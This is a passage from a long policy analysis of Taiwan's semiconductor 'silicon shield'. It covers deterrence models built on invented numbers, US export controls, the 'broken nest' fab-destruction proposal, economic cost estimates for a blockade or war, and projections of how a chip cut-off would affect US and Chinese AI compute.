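Here p is the chance of success and V is the value Beijing puts on gaining Taiwan. C is the expected cost of the war, including casualties, sanctions and the risk of escalation. L is the expected cost of losing Taiwanese chips. W is the value of waiting, apart from the chips. It includes the chance of gaining Taiwan later without a war, minus the political cost of leaving the dispute unsettled. McKinney and Harris call this political cost the "cost of restraint" and believe it has risen because most Taiwanese increasingly see themselves as separate from China.

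The numbers below are invented and use a scale where gaining Taiwan is worth 100. The margin is the left side of the inequality minus the right, so a positive margin means an attack.

| Invented case | p | C | W | Margin without chips | L | Margin with chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing expects an easy war | 0.8 | 40 | 5 | +35 | 10 | +25 | Attacks either way |
| Close decision | 0.6 | 50 | 5 | +5 | 10 | −5 | Chips prevent the attack |
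| Beijing expects a hard war | 0.4 | 60 | 5 | −25 | 10 | −35 | Waits either way |

Losing the chips changes the outcome only if the margin before counting that loss is positive but smaller than L. For most combinations of the other terms, the chips make no difference.

Under the intervention claim, chips change p and C instead. Suppose that in the close case Beijing sees a 50% chance that the United States will fight. If American forces stay out, p is 0.8 and C is 30, so attacking is worth 50 before counting the chips. If they fight, p is 0.4 and C is 70, so attacking is worth −30. The average is 10, as in the table. Each ten-point rise in the chance of American intervention lowers the value of attacking by 8, so a rise of about 13 points would deter China as much as losing all its Taiwanese chips. If Beijing expects American forces to make a large difference, the chips' effect on American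 policy could matter more than their effect on Chinese industry.

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows the real values, and the leadership may not think in these terms. Beijing also has more choices than attacking or waiting. The shield is weakest against pressure short of war, because a quarantine would harm China less than an invasion would, and a coerced settlement could leave the fabs running, which would bring L close to zero.

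### What conquest cannot capture

If China could seize TSMC's fabs and run them, the chips would be a reason to invade. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that China could not run them, because they depend on machines, software and chemicals that other countries control. The paper contrasts chips with the oil fields that Japan seized in what is now Indonesia during the Second World War. Capturing an oil field secures the oil, but capturing a fab would not secure ASML's factory in the Netherlands, the German suppliers of its lasers and mirrors, or the American design software. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made the same argument when he said that nobody could control the company by force. Whether he was right depends on the suppliers, which are discussed later.

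Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. They argue that trade deters war when it involves goods that a country can neither replace nor capture, and that the volume of trade matters much less. Russia's large energy exports did not stop it from invading Ukraine in 2022, because it could redirect them.

The journal article *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) tests the idea with a qualitative comparative analysis of which international crises escalated, covering all such crises. It compares ordinary trade with trade in global value chains, where several countries each supply part of a product. The article concludes that value chains have on the whole made conflict less likely and that moving production home could make it more likely. A case study of the chip industry and relations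 between Taipei, Beijing and Washington illustrates the mechanism.

Qualitative comparative analysis looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. The researcher scores each case between 0 and 1 on every condition and on the outcome, then calculates how consistently a combination goes with the outcome:

consistency = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ

In this formula, xᵢ is how far case i fits the combination and yᵢ is how far it shows the outcome. With yes-or-no scores, consistency is the share of cases fitting the combination that also show the outcome. In a hypothetical set of 20 crises with close value-chain ties, 18 of which stayed short of war, consistency would be 0.9. That would be little evidence that the ties helped prevent war if 90 percent of all other crises had also stayed short of war.

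The method can show whether a pattern has held in the past and identify exceptions, but it cannot produce a probability for Taiwan. Even five yes-or-no conditions give 32 possible combinations, some of which have no historical example. The closest match to a future war over Taiwan is the 2022 crisis, and a single case cannot establish a pattern. Countries with close value-chain ties also tend to be rich and friendly with one another, which might explain the peace between them. A study of crises also leaves out disputes that trade kept from escalating into crises.

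The case study has a similar limit. China has not invaded, as the theory predicts, but for most of the period it also lacked the forces to invade successfully. Pham and Scholten's argument about capture is stronger than their argument about deterrence. If China could not run the fabs, it would have one less reason to invade, but it would have a reason to hold back only if invading meant losing something it still had.

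### Expected trade and export controls

The American political scientist Dale Copeland makes this condition explicit in his trade-expectation theory. According to Pham and Scholten, the theory holds that interdependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect to keep their access to foreign goods and markets. A state that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may be more likely to start a war than a state that never depended on them. Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, and within months of an American embargo it went to war to seize other supplies.

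L in the inequality should therefore be the difference between the chips China expects to get in peacetime and those it expects to get after an attack. Suppose peacetime access is worth 12 and China would keep 2 after an attack through stockpiles and smuggling. Then L is 10, and the expected loss of chips prevents the attack in the close case. If export controls cut peacetime access to 5, L falls to 3, the margin rises to +2 and China attacks, even though its other losses from war are unchanged.

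Pham and Scholten accept part of Copeland's theory but think chips differ from oil, because Japan could hope to get oil by conquest, while China could not hope to get chips that way. This is a reason not to fear that China would invade for chips, but export controls have still removed China's stake in Taiwan's chip production.

McKinney and Harris argue in *Deterrence Gap* (2024) that the American controls of October 2022 have already weakened the shield. TSMC's business in China had roughly halved, the controls cut Chinese companies off from the best AI chips, and China can make more and more of the simpler ones at home. McKinney and Harris conclude that China will soon have no Taiwanese chip supply left to lose, and that the shield has become a "Silicon Magnet", since a country that can neither make nor buy advanced chips may decide to seize them. They cite Chen Wenling, an economist at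 a Chinese government think tank, who said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those against Russia. Because her remark was conditional and Chinese censors removed it, it is poor evidence that chips would cause an invasion.

Their claim that little remains to lose is also too strong. The controls target AI accelerators and a few blacklisted companies but still allow much of the trade. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company Xiaomi launched a phone with a processor that TSMC made on its 3 nm process. China's electronics exporters would lose far more than AI chips in a war. L has probably fallen a lot for Chinese AI companies but much less for the whole economy.

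The controls have also changed too often for anyone to know what to expect. Pham and Scholten note that Washington lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025, moved to case-by-case review of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, and later cleared its sale to about ten Chinese companies. They recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and published conditions for lifting them, so that Beijing has something to gain from restraint. They admit that their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects a war soon could reasonably prefer to keep China's AI industry short of chips now.

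### Could an American lead in AI provoke an attack?

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that US dependence on TSMC could also give China a reason to destroy it. If only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, he writes, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without an invasion. He would therefore let Nvidia sell chips to China and let Huawei and other Chinese companies order from TSMC again, so that Beijing had its own reasons to keep the fabs working. He would still ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China, to keep it from replacing TSMC.

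Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds the opposite view. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to the online magazine Domino Theory, he regards the chips as key inputs to systems that will reshape the balance of power. If he is right about those systems, selling the chips would give China military power now to reduce the risk of an attack that might never come.

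Thompson and Amodei agree that AI could decide the military balance, but they disagree about whether a China with powerful AI is more dangerous than a China with nothing to lose. In the close case, suppose export controls have already reduced L to 3, and China would gain 8 by denying new accelerators to the United States. The loss of 3 becomes a net gain of 5, and the margin in favour of attacking rises from 2 to 10. A missile strike without an invasion would not give Beijing control of Taiwan, so the gain from denying accelerators to the United States would have to outweigh all the harm to China from the war that might follow.

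Timing is a serious problem for Thompson's scenario, because the accelerators already in data centers would keep running after a strike. Pham and Scholten put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74 percent and China's at about 15 percent, though the Federal Reserve considers these figures uncertain. China's own fabs would keep producing, so it could narrow that lead over the following years, but that would be too late if American AI was about to become decisive. Beijing would have to strike early, before it could know whether the lead would ever be decisive.

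Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, see a similar danger but treat it as secondary. They expect political considerations to dominate Beijing's thinking about Taiwan, and they doubt that Chinese leaders believe human-level AI is close. They note that the best Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones. As long as that is true, the United States lacks the monopoly that Thompson's argument requires.

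His remedy is also hard to carry out in practice, because China has to agree to depend on American chips. Domino Theory points out that every Chinese order for the H200 passes through Nvidia to the US government for review, which shows Washington who is buying and how much. Chinese officials have also seen the rules change several times. They could buy the chips for now and keep building their own industry, which would give China the computing power that worries Amodei without the lasting dependence that Thompson wants.

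### Political aims

One person who doubts that the shield exists is Matthew Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration and wrote the chapter on deterring Beijing through semiconductors in the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*. He thinks Chinese leaders do not behave in ways that seem rational to people in democracies. If he is right, V is so large that an ordinary economic loss hardly matters by comparison.

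McKinney and Harris reply that Chinese leaders have tolerated the status quo in the strait for decades and have other goals that a war would endanger. The Communist Party has promised to turn China into a modern socialist power by 2049, for instance. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that unification could wait a hundred years and that he would not want Taiwan even if the United States handed it over, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Xi Jinping need not be as patient, but Mao's example shows that a leader can claim Taiwan and still weigh the consequences of taking it.

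Public opinion may have made it harder for China's leaders to put off unification. *Deterrence Gap* cites a 2013 survey in which 7 percent of respondents in China supported armed unification, and surveys from 2019 and 2020–21 in which slightly more than half did. Different researchers ran the surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain. People in China may also hesitate to tell a pollster that they disagree with the government.

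A better objection to the shield assumes that Beijing does weigh its options. In *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, McCallion (2022) argues that if China fears losing chips, it will wait until it can make its own and then attack. If it is willing to accept the far greater damage of fighting the United States, he argues, the loss of chips will not stop it. He cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 percent. His argument leaves out the alternative that Beijing is close to undecided, so that a small additional loss could change its decision. It also leaves out the value of delay, since postponing a war by ten years would greatly benefit Taiwan even if chips could not prevent it forever.

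### Would the United States fight for chips?

Writing for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, McCallion argues that the United States should not fight for Taiwan's chips because a war with China would do far more harm than losing them. He recommends easing tensions with Beijing and using the time gained to build fabs at home and in allied countries. He also warns that an American military build-up could persuade China to attack before its chances get worse.

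McCallion's advice concerns what Washington should do, but the shield depends on what Beijing expects Washington to do. Nuclear deterrence shows that a threat can deter even if carrying it out would be foolish. But if American leaders come to share McCallion's view and say so, Beijing will have reason to doubt the threat.

Chips also give Washington a better reason to break a blockade than to repel an invasion. By the time American forces had defeated an invasion, the fabs would probably have stopped, and many might be in ruins, leaving the United States without the chips it had fought for. In a blockade, the fabs could survive for weeks while they ran short of fuel, and American ships that broke through could keep them working.

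Analysts disagree about how TSMC's factories in Arizona affect this motive. Pham and Scholten expect the United States to become less willing to defend Taiwan once it makes enough chips at home. In the invented close case, with L at 10, a fall in the chance of intervention from 50 to 40 percent would change the margin from −5 to +3. Pham and Scholten object to rebuilding the whole supply chain inside the United States, but not to a few fabs in Arizona, which spread the risk and still depend on suppliers in allied countries.

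By contrast, Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that TSMC's investment gives Americans a larger economic interest in protecting Taiwan and may come to look like a bribe for military protection. Like McCallion, he denies that guarding fabs could justify a war.

Both effects are possible, and which one dominates will probably depend on how much production has moved. At present the Arizona fab ties the United States more closely to Taiwan, because its AI chips still need Taiwanese packaging. That tie would loosen if Arizona could make and package most of the accelerators the United States needs, but current plans do not come close to that before 2029. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that the move could tempt China to act early, since cutting off Taiwan would hurt the United States less with each plant that opened abroad. Once the plants were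 running, this reason to attack would fade, along with some of the American reason to defend the island.

Belief in the shield may have harmed Taiwan's defences. McCallion suggests that it contributed to the island's low military spending, which was about 2 percent of GDP in 2021.

### The "broken nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris proposed in 2021 to strengthen the shield by threatening to destroy the fabs. Their paper, *Broken Nest*, takes its title from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs could stay whole under a broken nest. They assumed China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they looked for a threat that did not require a war between the two powers. They wanted to make Taiwan "unwantable", as Mao had once found it.

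Under the plan, Taiwan would announce that no invader would get TSMC's factories and might install a mechanism to destroy them automatically once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate the engineers and cut off chip exports to China. Taiwan could also aim missiles at Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai. Guerrilla resistance, economic sanctions and even nuclear weapons for Japan and South Korea would add to the punishment, since McKinney and Harris did not think any one of these measures would be enough.

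How well a threat deters depends on its severity and the chance that it will be carried out. If the two are multiplied, a threat that would do China 10 units of harm but has a 20 percent chance of being carried out is worth 2. In the close case with export controls, where the margin is +2, that only makes Beijing indifferent. Taiwan would have to make the threat more believable, but so far its officials have made it less believable.

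Chen Ming-tong, then the head of Taiwan's intelligence service, told legislators in October 2022 that there was no plan to disable the plants. He thought none was necessary, because even if China captured the "golden hen", it could not make it lay golden eggs. In May 2023 the defence minister said that Taiwan would not let the United States destroy the plants. McKinney and Harris later wrote that such statements allow Beijing to conclude that it could take the industry intact.

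Taiwan's reluctance is understandable because the fabs are the most valuable part of its economy, and its people would need them after a war, whoever won. An automatic mechanism is supposed to get around this reluctance by removing the choice, but it would have to act before anyone knew whether the invasion would succeed. It could therefore destroy Taiwan's main industry for nothing if the alarm were false or the invasion failed. The plan also reinforces the restraint claim by undermining the intervention claim, since the United States would have no interest in saving fabs that had already been destroyed.

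A reply in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles and that an embargo on chips for China would work better than demolishing the fabs. The point about missiles is weak because most military electronics use older chips, and a wafer that enters a fab on the first day of an invasion would take three months to finish. The embargo is more credible than demolition because it would harm Taiwan less and Taiwan could reverse it. But it would deter China only if China was still buying the chips beforehand.

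The historical precedent that McKinney and Harris cite supports the same conclusion. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded, and Germany never did. But Sweden also sold Germany the ore for most of the war. Hitler could buy what he needed, and an invasion would have put the supply at risk. If the threat helped deter Germany, it did so together with the trade. By 2024 McKinney and Harris had come to a similar view about Taiwan, writing that the United States should have kept China dependent on Taiwanese chips for as long as possible.

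Foreign companies might be able to make a more believable threat. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the EUV machines remotely, which would stop leading-edge production without blowing anything up. Taiwan could then deny planning to destroy its own industry and still leave an invader unsure of getting a working fab. Neither a remote switch nor explosives would help much against a coerced settlement, because Taiwan's own government would have signed it and no one would have seized the fabs by force.

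## Economic and compute models: what a cut-off would do

Arguments about deterrence depend on how much each country would lose if Taiwan's chip supply stopped. The most detailed public estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics, which in February 2026 put the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of world output. It put the cost of a year-long blockade at 5.3 percent of world output. By comparison, world output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, the worst year of the Covid pandemic. Bloomberg's figures cover whole economies, so the effect on AI has to be estimated separately.

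### How Bloomberg Economics built its estimate

The February study describes five possible paths for the next five years: a war, a blockade, a further rise in tension, the status quo, and a lasting peace between Taipei and Beijing. It rates rising tension as the most likely and estimates that this would cost only 0.2 percent of world output in the first year. It does not model a coerced settlement, but it warns that if China gained control of Taiwan's chip industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island.

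For each path, the researchers estimate losses through chip supply, trade and finance. For chips, they start from Taiwan's 62 percent share of cutting-edge logic capacity and its 31 percent share of less advanced capacity. They then assume that output in the industries that use those chips falls by about the same percentage, because a chip can be a "golden screw", a part without which nobody can finish the product. A carmaker, for example, cannot sell a car that lacks a five-dollar chip. To estimate knock-on effects, such as lower steel sales when car plants stop, they use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

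A short calculation shows how much of the total comes directly from missing chips:

direct loss = s × c

Here s is the share of world output from industries that use chips directly, which Bloomberg Economics puts at 5.3 percent, and c is the cut in their production. In the blockade, c is between 30 and 60 percent, so the direct loss is 1.6 to 3.2 percent of world output. In the war, the direct loss is at most 4 percent, even if every such industry lost 75 percent of its production. More than half of the 9.6 percent loss therefore comes from knock-on effects, trade and finance.

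The researchers assume that a war would end all trade between the United States and China, and that American allies and China would put 50 percent tariffs on each other's goods. They also assume that ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia would have less capacity. To avoid double counting, they include only the larger of each industry's two losses, from missing chips or from missing customers. For example, a car plant that has no chips loses nothing more when it also loses its export market.

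The financial estimate uses the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. In the war scenario, it jumps by five standard deviations, about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in production of phones and other advanced electronics | 75 percent outside China | 60 percent |
| Cut in production of cars, home electronics and similar goods | 65 percent outside China | 30 percent |
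| Trade between the United States and China | Stops | 50 percent tariffs |
| Jump in the VIX | 5 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations |
| First-year loss, world | 9.6 percent | 5.3 percent |
| First-year loss, China | 11 percent | 8.9 percent |
| First-year loss, United States | 6.6 percent | 3.2 percent |
| First-year loss, Taiwan | 40 percent (assumed from other wars) | 12.5 percent |

China would do better in the war than its position might suggest because it would stop exporting its older chips. This would deprive other countries of 32 percent of the world's supply of such chips and limit the shortfall in Chinese factories to 30 percent. South Korea would lose 23 percent of its output and Japan 14.7 percent, both more than China.

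The assumption that production falls in proportion to chip supply could make the estimated loss too low or too high. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely in a war, the world would lose more than 15 percent of its output. But Bloomberg's own industry analysts expect large differences within advanced electronics. Smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80 percent, while PC revenue would fall by only 30 to 40 percent, because Intel has most of the PC market and could fill part of the gap. Manufacturers can also limit their losses by putting scarce chips into their most valuable products, as carmakers did in the 2021 shortage.

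The remaining chips also might not go to countries in proportion to their needs. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) describes European officials working through a scenario in which Taiwan's chip exports fall by half. The officials thought their economies would cope until delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan relies on it for military support. If that is right, Bloomberg's blockade figures are too high for the United States and too low for Europe.

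### Why other estimates differ

Bloomberg's estimate of China's loss in a war has fallen a great deal. USIP's *Costly Conflict* reports an earlier Bloomberg figure of 16.7 percent, and in February 2026 the figure was 11 percent. By June, Leonard was reporting a loss of about 14 percent for Germany, roughly twice that of the United States or China, which implies about 7 percent for China. The estimated loss for the whole world changed much less, from 10.2 percent to 9.6 and then to "more than 8".

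Different assumptions about older chips probably explain part of the change. *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, published by Bloomberg Economics in January 2024, assumed that a war would also cut off supplies of older chips from China, Japan and South Korea. The 2026 version assumes that China keeps its own supply for its factories. China's estimated loss can therefore vary by several percentage points depending on a single assumption, which is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as a measure of how strongly Beijing is deterred.

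An industry estimate from 2022 is higher for the United States. In *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, Mickle describes a report that the consultancy McKinsey wrote for the Semiconductor Industry Association. McKinsey estimated that a halt in Taiwanese chips would cut output by 11 percent in the United States and 16 percent in China. It linked Taiwan's chips to about $10 trillion of world output, while Bloomberg counts almost $6 trillion in the industries that use chips of any origin. The association wanted government subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to favour a large number, but it kept the report confidential, which makes exaggeration less likely.

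The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, estimates that a blockade would cost the world 2.8 percent of its output in the first year. It expects China to lose 7 percent and Taiwan nearly 40 percent. Its estimate of Taiwan's loss is three times Bloomberg's, though its global estimate is only about half as large, so it probably gives more weight to Taiwan's lost trade and less to factories elsewhere that would stop for lack of a part.

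Two other common figures do not measure lost output. Rhodium Group's 2022 paper *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* estimates that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of activity at risk. Most of this is $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips, and the rest is $565 billion in other trade with Taiwan and $270 billion in Chinese trade that depends on bank finance. Revenue is larger than output because a phone maker's sales, for example, include the cost of the parts it bought. However, the total leaves out sanctions, fighting and knock-on effects, and Rhodium calls it a floor.

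The other figure comes from a 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, cited by ITIF (2025), an American think tank. In it, a major disruption of trade with Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 percent. Most buyers could bear that increase, since chips are a small part of what a car or a medical device costs. But the estimate applies to a market where anyone who pays more can still get chips. Taiwan is the only supplier of nearly all AI accelerator designs, so in a cut-off buyers could not get new ones at any price.

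### Duration and the AI boom

Bloomberg Economics models both the war and the blockade as lasting a year, mainly so that the results can be compared with its other work. Its researchers think a war of a few months is plausible and that a blockade would be broken or lifted much sooner than a year. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), written for the German Marshall Fund, uses a minor conflict of several weeks and a major war of several months.

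A shorter blockade would cost less, but the loss would not shrink in proportion. The time that factories elsewhere go without chips is roughly

outage = D + R − S

where D is the length of the blockade, R is the time Taiwan's fabs need to restart and S is how long existing stocks last. Bloomberg expects stocks to run out within weeks and a restart to take months if the fabs have stood idle. McKinsey thought many large American technology companies had enough chips for several months.

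Suppose a restart takes three months and stocks last one. A three-month blockade then causes a five-month outage, which costs the world about 2.2 percent of output at Bloomberg's annual rate. A one-month blockade causes a three-month outage and costs 1.3 percent. Cutting the blockade by two-thirds therefore reduces the loss by only 40 percent. Two more months of stocks, which a government can arrange in advance, would reduce the loss as much as ending the blockade two months earlier.

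*Scared Strait*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, predicts that financial markets would react first and the rest of the economy would suffer more slowly. Investors could sell before any factory ran out of chips, so even a crisis that ended in a week could be expensive.

Bloomberg's model does not fully account for spending on AI data centers. Its production data date from 2022, before most of that spending, and it has no separate estimate for it. Much of the spending would stop in a cut-off because there would be no accelerators to install. Bloomberg acknowledges that a market crash and a slump in investment could make the American loss larger than 6.6 percent.

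The assumed financial shock also looks small for a war between the two largest economies. The VIX volatility index peaked at about 36 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but closed above 80 in March 2020. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion, so a 30 percent fall in their shares would wipe out $4.2 trillion of wealth. Households and companies usually spend less when they become poorer, although lost wealth is not itself lost output.

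The estimates agree better on who is more exposed to a blockade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 study that also traces chips through input-output tables. That study finds China 2.7 times as exposed to supply shocks as the United States. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China's losses are 2.8 times those of the United States. China assembles much of the world's electronics, so more of its factories would stop. The same comparison does not apply to AI, because American companies buy most of the accelerators.

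### AI after the last delivery

Existing data centers would keep running, so AI would mainly lose future growth, and growth has been very fast.

Epoch AI measures the stock of computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains the calculation, which divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world total had reached 15 million.

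The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. When sales grow by a steady factor, the installed stock soon grows by about the same factor. At that rate, the total would reach roughly 37 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If deliveries then stopped for a year, the world would have 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. After two years without deliveries, it would have 16 percent.

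Installed compute would keep rising for a while after a cut-off, so users would not notice the full effect at once. Accelerators can go unused for weeks or months after delivery, and Nvidia holds some unsold stock. Data center owners would also keep old chips that they had planned to replace. New data centers would have power and cooling but no chips to install.

After a cut-off, developers could still train models on their existing chips. A company could double the compute in a training run by running it for six months instead of three, or by taking chips away from other work, and better algorithms would get more from the same hardware. But training, research experiments and serving users all use the same stock of chips. Normally, a developer can expand all three with each delivery of new chips. Without those deliveries, a larger training run would mean fewer experiments or slower service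 for customers.

A cut-off would probably disrupt serving users more than training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Newer accelerators have faster memory and better connections, which matter a great deal for long tasks. After a year without them, capacity for agents would be about 22 percent of what the trend predicts. AI companies would have to raise prices or limit use, and businesses that had replaced staff or software with agents might be unable to switch back quickly.

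The owners of data centers would decide who got the remaining compute. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute from such companies, several of which train competing models. Existing contracts would protect OpenAI and Anthropic for a time, but the owners would have a strong reason to keep more compute for themselves when those contracts ended. A cut-off could therefore change the balance between American AI companies sooner than the balance between countries.

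Some chips would also fail. Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model in 2024 lists about 200 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days, on a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 8 percent of its chips a year. The real loss was probably smaller, because technicians can fix many faults with a restart or a repair. Even at 8 percent a year, two-thirds of the stock would still be working after five years. Failures would therefore matter less than lost growth at first, but a cut-off lasting most of a decade would make AI services shrink.

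### Would China overtake the United States?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an invasion of Taiwan could reverse the West's lead in AI. Defense One (2025), a military news outlet, likewise suggested that a takeover might give China an enduring advantage. The argument is that China would keep adding chips from its own fabs after a cut-off, while the United States would add hardly any.

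China has depended on Taiwan for AI chips too. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, of which 2.7 million, nearly 60 percent, would be Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market. TSMC made those chips, as well as some of the dies in Huawei's accelerators before the United States closed that route. Smuggled chips are also made in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that they amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A cut-off would end the supply of both the Nvidia chips designed for China and the smuggled ones.

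The other reply is that the United States has a much larger stock of chips than China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but argued that the United States had far more chips, and more advanced ones. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also argues that compute decides the race, partly because TSMC depends on equipment from America and its allies. That dependence gives Washington influence over TSMC only while TSMC is producing. The existing stock is the stronger argument, and simple arithmetic shows how long it would last.

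CSIS projected 14.3 million accelerators for the United States at the end of 2025. If the United States adds a million chips a year after the cut-off and China adds b million, the ratio after t years is

ratio = (14.3 + a·t) / (4.6 + b·t)

Over a very long time, this ratio approaches a/b, whatever the starting stocks. If b is larger than a, the two countries reach parity after 9.7/(b − a) years. CSIS credited Huawei with 1.9 million accelerators over 2024 and 2025, or 0.95 million a year. If China kept adding accelerators at that rate and the United States added none, parity would take about ten years.

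These counts treat a weak chip and a strong one as equal, which overstates China's share of compute. Epoch AI's newer figures, which weight chips by performance, show that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. Applying those shares to 37 million H100-equivalents gives about 27 million for the United States and 3.7 million for China at the end of 2026, a ratio of about seven to one.

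For a, packaging currently limits output without Taiwan to at most about 540,000 accelerators a year. The TPUs that Google's partner Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each. At that average, the output comes to 1.4 million H100-equivalents a year if the United States gets all of it. For b, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The world's stock grew by about 22 million H100-equivalents during the year, so Huawei's output would be below 0.9 million even if Nvidia had supplied all of that growth. Nvidia's real share is smaller, so 0.9 million leaves some room for China's other chip designers.

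| Case, starting from 27 million and 3.7 million | a (million a year) | b (million a year) | American lead after 5 years | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new American chips, Chinese output unchanged | 0 | 0.9 | 3.3 to 1 | 26 years |
| Some packaging outside Taiwan | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.1 to 1 | Never |
| No new American chips, Chinese output tripled | 0 | 2.7 | 1.6 to 1 | 9 years |

Uncertainty about smuggling hardly changes the result. If China had 15 percent of the world's compute instead of 10, parity in the top row would come after 24 years. Chip wear matters more, because it removes more chips from the country with the larger stock. If both countries lost 8 percent of their chips a year, parity in that row would come after about 14 years.

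The growth of Chinese production matters most. If China doubled its output every year from 0.9 million and the United States added nothing, China would catch up during the fifth year. Epoch AI expects much slower growth, and thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if China cannot buy foreign memory. At the market's current pace, Nvidia's output would grow about sixfold over those two years, so Huawei's would rise by about half, or 25 percent a year. At that rate, China would take nine years to catch up. Even this growth could be hard to achieve, because a war would probably also cut China off from foreign spare parts and chemicals. If China could run captured fabs in Taiwan, its output would be far higher and none of these cases would apply.

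Chinese chips may also be less useful than their rated performance implies. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unreliable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for several more years. A cut-off would force these developers to use Chinese chips, which would probably speed up improvements to the software.

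CSIS objects to using national totals, arguing that China needs only enough compute in one place for one laboratory to match the best American one, and that the government could bring it together. Ownership data partly support this. The five largest American owners each hold 14 percent of the world's compute on average, while China as a whole holds about 10 percent. A Chinese laboratory with most of China's compute could therefore compete with an American company that rents only a share of a cloud provider's chips. But China has not yet built on that scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

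A cut-off would therefore reduce the American lead but not end it for years. If the United States got no new chips, its lead would fall from about seven to one to six to one in the first year. Without a cut-off, the lead would probably grow, given Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that the United States has more future growth to lose, but the reversal they describe would require rapid Chinese expansion, captured fabs or a very long interruption. The existing stock of chips matters most if AI transforms military power within two or three years, but over ten years it matters more which country can build new fabs faster.

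### How long recovery would take

If the fabs survived a blockade, production could resume within months. New accelerators would then take at least four months to reach customers, since making the wafers alone takes three. Chips from half-finished wafers could arrive sooner if those wafers had stayed in good condition.

Replacing destroyed fabs would take years. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries after a permanent loss. That estimate is now out of date. TSMC alone plans to spend at least $60 billion in 2026, and its first Arizona fab took more than four years from announcement to volume production, even with help from the company's operations in Taiwan. After a war, many of the engineers who trained the Arizona staff might be dead, trapped in Taiwan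 or working under Chinese control.

Governments could speed up rebuilding by waiving permits and paying for overtime, but they could not quickly produce more EUV lithography machines. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, and TSMC probably has well over 100. At that rate, replacing 100 would take more than two years of ASML's entire output and leave none for Samsung, Intel or other customers.

There would be no idle capacity to make up for the lost production. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) found that chip production had already become a binding constraint on AI. Mickle reports that even with $200 billion of planned spending on American fabs through 2030, the United States would make only about 10 percent of the world's chips that year. Restoring leading-edge production to Taiwan's current volume would probably take at least five years and could plausibly take ten.

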